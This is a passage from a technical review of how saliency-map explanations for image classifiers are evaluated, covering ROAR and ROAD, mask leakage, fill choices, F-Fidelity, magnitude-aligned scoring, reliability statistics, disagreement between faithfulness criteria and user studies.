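Simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation are popular methods, but they did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps across the noisy copies.

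However, ROAR doesn't test the network that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, count it as a new source of error. *GANMEX* (2020) says ROAR indicates the key features of a dataset more than those of one model. Suppose either headlight is enough to identify a car, but the original network learned to use only the left one. A faithful map marks the left headlight. Once the evaluator removes it from every image, the new network learns to use the right headlight. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

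Hooker and colleagues expect to detect such redundancy by testing several removal levels, since accuracy should drop once every copy of the evidence is gone. But a map can be faithful to the original network without ranking the right headlight next.

Their own artificial example has the same difficulty. Each data point has 16 features, and only the first four depend on the quantity $z$ that decides the label:

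$$x_j = 0.1\,a_j z + d_j\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_j$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The weight $a_j$ is zero except for the first four features, $d_j$ is a fixed weight for each feature, and $\eta$ and $\epsilon_j$ are noise. They removed the twelve other features first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve (75%) were gone. Without retraining, it fell early, which they treat as a failure of the simpler test. But the noise $\eta$ is in all 16 features, so a least-squares model gives weight to the twelve others in order to subtract it, and removing them harms that model. The simpler test was therefore right that the model relies on those twelve features, while ROAR, which retrains, was right that the label can be predicted without them.

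ROAR also gives better scores to smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10's small photographs. With three methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper's own method scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing the method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in ROAR and its successor, ROAD. Part of the cause is probably that neighbouring pixels are similar. When scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours still contain most of the same information, whereas using a smooth map removes whole patches.

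### When the mask gives the answer away

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out how this affects the result.

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the evaluator blanks it out. The object is gone, but the new network can learn that a hole on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays perfect, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

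Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

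With left and right equally common, the mask carries one bit. A plain fill makes the hole obvious, so seeing the mask as well adds nothing and the third term is zero. The altered image then carries $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill hides the hole completely, the third term is 1 and the total is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal about an image's class by training a ResNet-18 on masks from CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. It classified almost 80% of the masks correctly, compared with 85% for full images.

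They therefore looked for a fill that is hard to spot. Their noisy linear fill sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the direct neighbours counting twice as much as the diagonal ones:

$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in N_p} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in D_p} x_q$$

Here $N_p$ contains the four direct neighbours of pixel $p$, and $D_p$ the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so the software solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages. ROAD (RemOve And Debias) uses this fill and skips the retraining.

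Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 under different settings and computed the rank correlation between the results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
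| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Leakage explains some of the disagreement in the first row. It keeps a retrained network's accuracy high in both removal orders, which hurts a map's score when the important pixels are removed first and helps it when they are removed last. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad ranked worst in the first order and best in the second. Its masks were also the ones that gave almost 80% accuracy on their own. With the noisy linear fill, it ranked best in both orders.

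But this leakage can't explain the second row, because a network that never trains on masks can't learn what their shapes mean. The fixed colour itself presumably confused that network. Rong and colleagues say the leakage affects many earlier evaluations that used a fixed fill, including the RISE paper's. Their mask experiment doesn't show this for RISE, whose deletion test involves no retraining, although a hole shaped like a familiar object could still have an effect.

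The last two rows support skipping the retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33 seconds with ROAD. The fill's weakness is that it restores an isolated missing pixel almost exactly, because direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, but leaves a smooth blur in the middle of a large hole. This may be why ROAD shares ROAR's bias towards blurry maps.

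### Forty ways to hide pixels

Blücher and colleagues tested how much the fill matters when everything else stays the same. They compared five fills: the dataset's mean colour, patches from another training image, a colour drawn from the image itself, surrounding pixels extended by a standard inpainting algorithm, and new content generated by a diffusion model. They combined each fill with four segment counts and two versions of ResNet-50, then used each of these 40 set-ups to rank several gradient-based methods, LRP and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs.

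Segment removal produced 17 different rankings when it started with the most influential segments and 23 when it started with the least influential. Integrated Gradients beat LRP and the simple gradient map when the most influential segments were removed first and replaced with patches from another image, but it came last of the three when the diffusion model filled them in. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a particular method could pick the set-up in which it wins.

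They characterise each set-up by $R$, the area under the curve for random removal. A high $R$ means that the network keeps recognising the original class as more of the image disappears, which they take as a sign that the altered images are reliable. The diffusion model gave the highest values. The choice of fill affected $R$ most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the segments.

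Judging fills by eye is risky, because a picture that looks bizarre to a person may be easy for a particular network to recognise. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture but were trained differently. The version trained with more elaborate augmentation (modified copies of the images) confidently recognised pictures with large mean-coloured patches, while the standard version did much worse on them.

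However, a high $R$ doesn't prove that a fill is good. A fill that left every pixel unchanged would get the highest $R$, and the mean-coloured Eskimo dog would also score well. $R$ measures how much the network can still recognise, but not whether it does so from the visible pixels or from information the fill failed to hide.

$R$ is more useful for explaining why the two removal orders disagree. Let $A_{\text{most}}$ be the area under the curve when the most influential segments go first, and $A_{\text{least}}$ the area when the least influential go first. The improvement over random removal is $R - A_{\text{most}}$ in one case and $A_{\text{least}} - R$ in the other. If $R$ is 0.2, no map can beat chance by more than 0.2 in the first test, while the second leaves room for 0.8. A destructive fill therefore squeezes the methods together in the first test, and a gentle one squeezes them together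 in the second. Adding the two improvements removes $R$:

$$(R - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - R) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

This is the symmetric relevance gain that Pihlgren and Främling later used. With it, the 40 set-ups produced seven different rankings, and the remaining differences were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across set-ups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate improvements.

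The subtraction corrects for a shift that affects every map equally. It doesn't correct for effects that depend on the map, such as a fill that restores scattered pixels but not compact patches, or for the advantage of a method that uses the same fill as the test. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values by hiding segments with the inpainting algorithm and scored 0.47 in a test that used the same algorithm. Shapley values based on the mean colour scored 0.40, still ahead of LRP at 0.35, so the shared fill explains only part of the lead in this case.

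### Leaving patches out altogether

Vision transformers can avoid fills by using attention masking to exclude selected patches from the computation. Convolutional networks can't skip patches this way. Blücher and colleagues found that a transformer's response to omitted patches closely resembled its response to a diffusion fill, even in its intermediate activations. The two procedures have little in common, so this similarity is some evidence that neither badly distorts the result.

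Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking with three fills in their breast MRI study, where a transformer classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. After the usual normalisation, they used −10 as "black" and 10 as "white", both outside the range of any test image. The third fill was the lowest intensity in each image. They evaluated seven saliency methods on 116 test samples: Last-layer Attention, Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The table gives deletion scores for some of these methods, where lower is better.

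| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats the random ranking by only 0.008, and the confidence intervals overlap. With attention masking, the gap is 0.176. Grad-CAM's score hardly changes, so nearly all of the change in the gap comes from the random ranking. Black patches seem to wreck the output wherever they are placed. The scores with black patches are also close to one third, which is the average over three classes if a network gives the same output for every image.

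Filling the hidden pixels with the lowest intensity in each image separates Grad-CAM from chance by 0.153, nearly as much as attention masking does. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that with fixed-intensity fills the saliency methods perform much like random masking. That is true for black, but not for the lowest intensity, which is also a fixed fill. The main problem therefore seems to be fill values that never occur in a scan. An evaluator who can't use attention masking could get most of the benefit by using a value within the normal range.

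They also write that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Among the class-specific methods, the ranking depends on it less than one might expect. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places in all four columns, and HiResCAM always comes last. The replacement mostly changes how far the methods are from chance, and the order of the top two depends on differences well within the uncertainty.

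The study's second comparison concerns whether a map is specific to a class. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout produce one map per image, whatever the class, while the other five methods produce one per class. Deletion tracks the score for a particular class, which puts the class-agnostic methods at a disadvantage. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made class-agnostic versions of the other five by averaging their maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class wouldn't cancel.

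| Method (attention masking) | Deletion, class-specific | Deletion, class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer Attention | | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | | 0.413 |

Without class information, Gradient Attention Rollout is no better than plain attention, and Grad-CAM is considerably worse. So part of the original advantage came from using class information. For Grad-CAM, the switch to absolute gradients may also have worsened the results, since the averaged version both removes class information and uses absolute gradients.

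These results all come from one task and one architecture, and from a network with an accuracy of only 0.57. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should be as faithful to a weak network as to a strong one. That is right in principle, but the methods might still rank differently on a stronger network. The paper also gives GMAR's deletion score under attention masking as 0.412 in one place and 0.445 in another, without explaining the difference.

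### Preparing the network for gaps

Another option, used in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), is to fine-tune the original network on images with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of each image. Because the gaps are chosen at random and not from a saliency map, their shape can't reveal the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate every method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each one.

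The test then has to stay within what the network has practised. If a map marks $s$ of an image's $D$ pixels as important, the evaluator removes a random selection of them, whose size is

$$k = \min(\alpha s,\ \beta D)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the marked pixels that the evaluator aims to remove. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels, the map marks 20,000 of them, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Half of the marked area is 10,000 pixels, but $\beta$ caps removal at 10% of the image, or 5,000 pixels. The score is the resulting fall in accuracy, averaged over random selections of pixels. A second score measures the change in accuracy when pixels are removed from the unmarked area, which should be small if the map is good.

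To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded an explanation method with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the correct order in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier metrics did on images, time series and text. The ordinary version of the metric, with no fine-tuning or cap, sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. The check is sensible, but ranking different methods is harder because their maps differ in more ways than the amount of noise.

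A milder form of the objection to ROAR also applies to fine-tuning. The tuned network starts from the original one's weights, but training on randomly masked images encourages it to rely on more of the image. A map that was faithful to the original network could be less faithful to the tuned one.

Nielsen and colleagues keep the original network and remove no pixels. Their test, EvalAttAI, adds a scaled-down copy of the saliency map to the image, which shifts each pixel slightly in proportion to its score, and measures how far accuracy falls. The altered images stay close to real ones. But a gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change moves the output fastest, so the test favours gradient maps by construction. Nielsen and colleagues expected the simple gradient to be the most faithful method, and it did best.

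Synthetic images allow cleaner removal. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of artificial birds from which an evaluator can remove individual body parts without leaving a patch of arbitrary colour to confuse the network. A bird with a missing part may still be out of distribution, however, unless the network also trained on incomplete birds.

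## Do the metrics agree with one another?

Deletion and insertion use a saliency map only to rank pixels, so two maps with the same ranking always get the same scores. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this on a photograph of a bird. They took a map from Score-CAM, an activation-based method, multiplied its values by a constant and applied a softmax. This preserves the ranking, but larger constants concentrate the map in fewer places. The four maps in their example look quite different but have identical deletion and insertion scores.

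### What a ranking leaves out

Gomez and colleagues proposed measures for two of the missing properties. Sparsity is how focused a map is. After rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1, they divide its highest value by its mean:

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{S_{\max}}{S_{\text{mean}}} = \frac{1}{S_{\text{mean}}}$$

This metric doesn't use the model, so a saliency map with a single bright dot in the wrong corner would score extremely well. Gomez and colleagues intend it only to complement other metrics.

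In a calibrated map, a region with twice the saliency has twice the effect on the class score. To measure calibration, they run the usual deletion procedure and compute the linear correlation between each region's saliency and the drop in class score when that region is removed (deletion correlation). Insertion correlation instead uses the rise in class score when each region is inserted. The table shows their results for a ResNet50 on CUB-200-2011, a bird photograph dataset.

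| Method | Sparsity | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 6.63 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 0.0279 | 0.18 |
| Ablation CAM | 8.54 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.0215 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 6.73 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.0161 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.28 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.0286 | 0.16 |
| Score-CAM | 5.96 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.0207 | 0.27 |

Four of the five methods come first in at least one column. Insertion correlation is close to zero throughout, which Gomez and colleagues explain by saying that the methods were not designed to be calibrated.

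The measure may also be partly responsible, because the effect of hiding a region depends on what is already hidden. In the four-segment example, where either A or B is enough for a high class score, the deletion correlation is only 0.58 for a map that gives A and B a 1 and C and D a 0, which seems as good as a map can be. This is because hiding A doesn't change the class score, and then hiding B lowers it by 0.8. Adding a constant to every score in the map also changes the ratios in the definition of calibration but not the correlation.

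Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, set out to penalise exactly this kind of offset. Let $h_k$ be the class score after $k$ steps of insertion, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $d_k$ be the share of the map's total magnitude that lies in the pixels restored so far:

$$d_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} |A_i|}{\sum_i |A_i|}$$

If saliency is proportional to effect, the two curves coincide. Magnitude aligned scoring (MAS) subtracts the gap between them from the ordinary insertion score:

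$$\text{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k h_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k |h_k - d_k|$$

The deletion version compares the falling class score with $1-d_k$ and adds the gap, since a lower deletion score is better. In both versions, the software clips the resulting curve to the range 0 to 1.

Their main example is a photograph of a warplane. A variant of Integrated Gradients scores 0.992 on insertion and Guided Backpropagation scores 0.975, although the first map is noisy and the second is clean. MAS subtracts penalties of 0.183 and 0.067, which gives final scores of 0.809 and 0.908 and reverses the order. When Walker and colleagues added a constant to whole maps, the scores from RISE's metrics and from the information curves of the XRAI paper didn't change, while MAS scores changed in every test. This result follows from the MAS formula, so it confirms that MAS works as its designers intended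 but doesn't show that they chose the right goal.

Redundant evidence again causes trouble in the four-segment example, where MAS prefers the map that leaves out half of the evidence. The map that scores A and B equally gets 0.75 on MAS insertion (with the trapezoid rule), because restoring A brings back the whole class score but only half of the map's magnitude. A map that scores only A gets 0.875. MAS deletion gives both maps 0.375 if B comes second in both orders, because the penalty can only raise the curve, which is already at its ceiling.

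### Does a metric give the same ranking on every image?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of the metrics themselves. The researchers couldn't check whether a metric was valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to, without knowing the correct maps. But a valid metric must also be reliable, so they checked reliability with statistics that psychologists use for their own tests. In their analogy, each saliency method is a test, each image is a rater who administers all the tests, and the metric provides the scores.

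The experiment used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with 86% accuracy, and all 10,000 test images. It compared four saliency methods (the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition and a fast version of SHAP) with a Sobel edge filter as a baseline. One metric was AOPC over the first 100 of the 1,024 pixels, removing either the most or the least relevant first. The other was the correlation between a pixel's saliency and the drop in class score when only that pixel was altered, measured on 100 randomly chosen pixels. Both metrics were computed twice, once replacing pixels with the dataset mean and once with random colours.

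Their main statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the ranking of the methods varies from image to image, and $D_e$ is how much it would vary by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Metric | Mean fill | Random fill | Mean fill, without edge filter | Random fill, without edge filter |
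|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The best value is 0.48, and even that is partly due to the edge filter, whose rank is more consistent across images than the ranks of the real methods.

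Alpha can be low even when the average result is clear. Suppose one method beats another on 60% of images. Two randomly chosen images then disagree 48% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and alpha is only 0.04. Yet over 10,000 images the standard error of that 60% is half a percentage point, so it is clear which method wins more often. Tomsett and colleagues' confidence intervals for the averages were very narrow. Their result is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a particular map is the best available, but much less of one for someone choosing a default method for a large collection.

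The average rankings also depended on which pixels were removed first. When the most relevant pixels went first, gradient times input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on the fill. When the least relevant went first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest and gradient times input ranked last. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, filling the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't erase it, so for maps that mark edges, the class score falls little whether the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Second, gradient times input and SHAP have negative scores, so "least relevant first" starts with the pixels that supposedly count against the class. Removing those should raise the class score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no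 room for a rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat a random order.

They also correlated the metrics with one another across images, separately for each method. The single-pixel correlation was only weakly related to most-relevant-first AOPC, with coefficients from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The correlation between AOPC under the two removal orders ranged from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for SHAP. Because a high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, the 0.77 means that the images on which SHAP did well by one test were mostly those on which it did badly by the other. This is probably because some images lose their class score easily whichever pixels are removed, so both AOPC values reflect the image more than the map.

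The same suspicion applies to the remaining statistic, inter-method reliability, which is high when images that score well with one saliency method also score well with the others. A metric that measured only how fragile each image is, and ignored the maps, would score perfectly on it. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats inter-method reliability as desirable. Most-relevant-first AOPC did best on it, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67.

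Tomsett and colleagues used one small network, so they present these results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable. Alpha depends on the combination of metric, network, images and methods. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) therefore tries to make metric rankings more consistent by changing how the classifier is trained.

Walker and colleagues used alpha to compare MAS with older metrics on 5,000 images from ImageNet and RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes. With a ResNet-101, the MAS version of deletion raised alpha from 0.378 to 0.678 on ImageNet and from 0.181 to 0.497 on RESISC45. No version of MAS exceeded 0.50 on RESISC45 with either network. They also chose three very different-looking maps for each comparison, because they argued that no metric could consistently rank similar ones. With maps that different, a metric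 that only counted noisy pixels would be highly consistent without running the network, and the MAS penalty partly counts those pixels. The gain in alpha is real, but it doesn't show that MAS measures faithfulness better than the older metrics.

### Later reliability tests

Hedström and colleagues built their checks for steadiness and responsiveness into a tool called MetaQuantus. It adds noise to the image or multiplies the network's weights by random factors. The noise is either small enough to leave the prediction unchanged or disruptive enough to change it. The tool then checks whether the metric's scores and its ranking of methods stay about the same under small noise, and whether its scores drop under disruptive noise. The overall result is the average of four numbers, each between 0 and 1.

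On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, the ancestor of deletion, averaged 0.698, and faithfulness correlation averaged 0.480. Faithfulness correlation hides random groups of pixels and correlates each group's total saliency with the drop in class score. The gap comes largely from how stable the rankings were. Under small noise, about 71% of the methods kept their rank with pixel-flipping and about 34% with faithfulness correlation. The experiment ranked only three methods, so a random shuffle would leave 33% in place on average. The rankings from faithfulness correlation were therefore no more stable than chance, perhaps because its random groups add noise.

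The pointing game failed in the opposite way. Its rankings barely changed under small noise (0.90 to 0.94), but scrambling the network's weights lowered its scores in only 2.6% of comparisons. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large object masks, which a map can hit by chance. The calculation also counts ties as failures, and ties are common because each result is either a hit or a miss.

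The averages understate how well the metrics did, because one of the four numbers in each average is the mean p-value of a test for whether small noise shifts the scores. If there is no systematic shift, that mean will be around 0.5, so an otherwise perfect metric would average about 0.875 instead of 1.

### Images with known evidence

Testing a metric's validity requires images whose relevant features are known. Tomsett and colleagues first tried this with generated images like those used to test human visual reasoning. They could obtain correct maps only for very simple models, and the results didn't match their later findings with more complex models.

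Other researchers construct the data so that they know something in advance about which regions should matter. For their BAM benchmark (2019), Yang and Kim pasted objects onto photographs of scenes, then trained one network to identify the object and another to identify the scene. The pasted object should matter more to the first network, so researchers can check a saliency map without knowing the exact importance of each pixel. FunnyBirds allows a similar check on parts of an object, because its birds' beaks and wings can be removed. Lin and colleagues use adversarial patches to cause errors, so they know where in the image the cause is.

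These benchmarks mainly test saliency methods. To validate a metric, a researcher would have to run it on maps whose correct order is known and count how often it ranks them correctly. The F-Fidelity study did this, but only with maps degraded by increasing noise. As with any synthetic images, the network may also not use the intended features.

### Opposite rankings of the same maps

Most of these tests assume that the metrics are trying to measure one thing. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega dispute this. They begin with three criteria. Write $s(x)$ for the class score and $\phi$ for the saliency scores. Infidelity asks how well the map predicts the effect of a change $I$ to the input:

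$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

The other two apply to a set $R$ of marked features, such as the top two segments. Sufficiency is the loss when only $R$ stays visible, and comprehensiveness is the loss when only $R$ is hidden:

$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

An explanation is better when its infidelity and sufficiency are low and its comprehensiveness is high. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were designed for text, where $R$ is a set of words, but they correspond to the keep-only and hide-only tests for images.

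Two criteria are "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, they rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for every pair of the three criteria with a single example. The input has four features, which can be thought of as segments 1 to 4, and a class score of 20 when all are visible. (Dividing by 20 turns the scores into probabilities.) Hiding one segment lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two segments visible, the score is 1 for segments 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. For infidelity, each change $I$ hides one segment.

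| Saliency of segments 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores best on one criterion. The first map gives the exact effect of removing any one segment, so its infidelity is zero. But segments 1 and 2 do almost nothing without the others, so this map has the worst sufficiency. Segments 3 and 4 look unimportant when hidden one at a time, but hiding both leaves only segments 1 and 2, which give a score of 1, so the third map scores best on comprehensiveness.

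Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to three choices in a metric's design: which altered inputs it compares with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. They rewrite eight published criteria in these terms. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for instance, both reward a drop in class score and differ only in what they hide, since AOPC averages over a growing set of regions. Insertion rewards a high score on the restored regions. The choices matter because a saliency map is ambiguous. It could mean that the output depends on the bright regions, that those regions are enough by themselves to produce the output, or that each number predicts the effect of a change to the input.

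### Measurement error or different questions?

Metrics can disagree because of error in measuring the same quantity, in which case better metrics should reduce the disagreement. They can also disagree because they test different claims, and more careful measurement will not remove that disagreement.

The four-segment proof shows that the second kind of disagreement exists, since it involves no sampling or unnatural fill and every number in it is exact. But a constructed example can't show how much of the disagreement in real benchmarks has this cause, and some of it clearly doesn't. Metrics that differ only in their fill are meant to test the same claim, yet Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77 between such pairs. Two other results also point to error. The correction by Blücher and colleagues reduced the number of different rankings across 40 set-ups to seven, and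 in the breast MRI study, black patches hid most of Grad-CAM's lead over chance. Shanklin and colleagues accept that both readings can be true and that the choice of fill may belong under either.

The low correlations Tomsett and colleagues found between different metrics may partly reflect noise, which weakens the evidence that the metrics measure different things. A noisy measure correlates poorly with any other, and the single-pixel measure used only 100 pixels per image. Its correlation with AOPC was 0.34 or less, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well its scores from one sample of 100 pixels correlate with its scores from another.

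A more direct check is available for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If every segment adds a fixed amount to the class score, then for any marked set

$$\text{SUFF} + \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(\emptyset)$$

where $s(\emptyset)$ is the score with everything hidden. The right side is the same for all maps of an image, so the two criteria must rank them identically. In the example above, the sums are 33, 28 and 33 instead of 20, which reveals that the segments interact. An evaluator could compute these sums for a real network and then repeat the calculation with a gentler fill. Sums that move towards the predicted value would suggest that the first fill had confused the network. If they stay away from it, interaction between segments becomes the more likely cause, and no improvement in measurement will make the criteria agree.

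Where the questions differ, the choice between them has to depend on how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues consider American credit law, which requires a lender to give an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while a missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. The split is a defensible way to share out responsibility, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should fix. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, for example,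 the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The same issue arises with images when the question is comparative. Elisha and colleagues point out that deletion and insertion only test explanations of why the network chose a class, while a user may want to know why it chose "sports car" over "convertible". For that question, they hide the marked pixels and track the difference between the two class scores. Fur texture may explain why a dog is a husky and not a shih-tzu without explaining why it isn't a cat, so the same map can deserve a good score for the first comparison and a bad one for the second.

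### Do the metrics agree with user studies?

In the user study by Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped participants most, although the automatic metrics mostly favoured Guided Backpropagation. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of that class's images a ResNet50 would classify correctly.

| Method | Average error of estimates | Insertion | Deletion | Share of map inside object box |
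|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 0.9013 | 0.1273 | 0.39 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 0.8504 | 0.0687 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 0.8744 | 0.1277 | 0.41 |

The method that helped people most scores best on insertion, but not on deletion or the box measure. Kares and colleagues also tested, within each method, whether people did better on classes whose maps had better scores, and found a different pattern. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. For LIME, a 0.1 improvement in the deletion score went with an error about 2.4 points smaller. Better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME and had no detectable association with estimates for the other two methods. Better box-measure scores went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.

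These associations are fragile. The metric values vary only between the 12 classes, however many people take part. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes, so if one class was hard to judge and happened to have poor deletion scores, that coincidence would look like evidence for the metric. Three methods and seven metrics also meant 21 separate analyses, some of which could look significant by chance.

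Even a strong association would not show which metric measures faithfulness best. Participants had to judge how often the network is right about a whole class, while deletion and insertion concern what its output depends on in one image. A map can correctly show what the output depends on in an image and still be little help in judging how often the network is right about the class.

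## Can a map score well and still mislead?

RISE masks an image many times and averages the resulting class scores. Deletion and insertion do the same, so RISE may have an advantage on these tests unrelated to how well it explains the network.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, trace such an advantage in the simplest case, a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so any map that ranks pixels by $w_i x_i$ gets the best possible deletion score. RISE does this, because for a linear model with independent masks its formula reduces to

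$$S_i = \mu + (1-p)\,w_i x_i$$

where $\mu$ is the average output over all masks and $p$ is the probability of keeping a pixel. The sliding window also produces this ranking, but so do gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which mask nothing. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, the output changes by $w_i/2$ on average, which depends only on the weight. Picard and colleagues' best methods are then the simple gradient and SmoothGrad. (Because the printed noise is never negative, the output actually falls fastest when the most negative weights go first, which reverses the gradient's own order.) In a linear model, then, the advantage comes from sharing a replacement value with the test, whether or not the method uses masks.

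With real networks, masking the image to make a map doesn't guarantee a good score either. Cooper and colleagues expected HiPe and RISE to do well on insertion because both alter the input much as the test does. HiPe had the highest insertion score on COCO, but RISE came fifth of nine methods. HiPe came seventh on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives another reason why RISE does well on insertion. Deletion favours maps that mark important regions sharply, and finer grids improve deletion scores, but RISE's grid is coarse.

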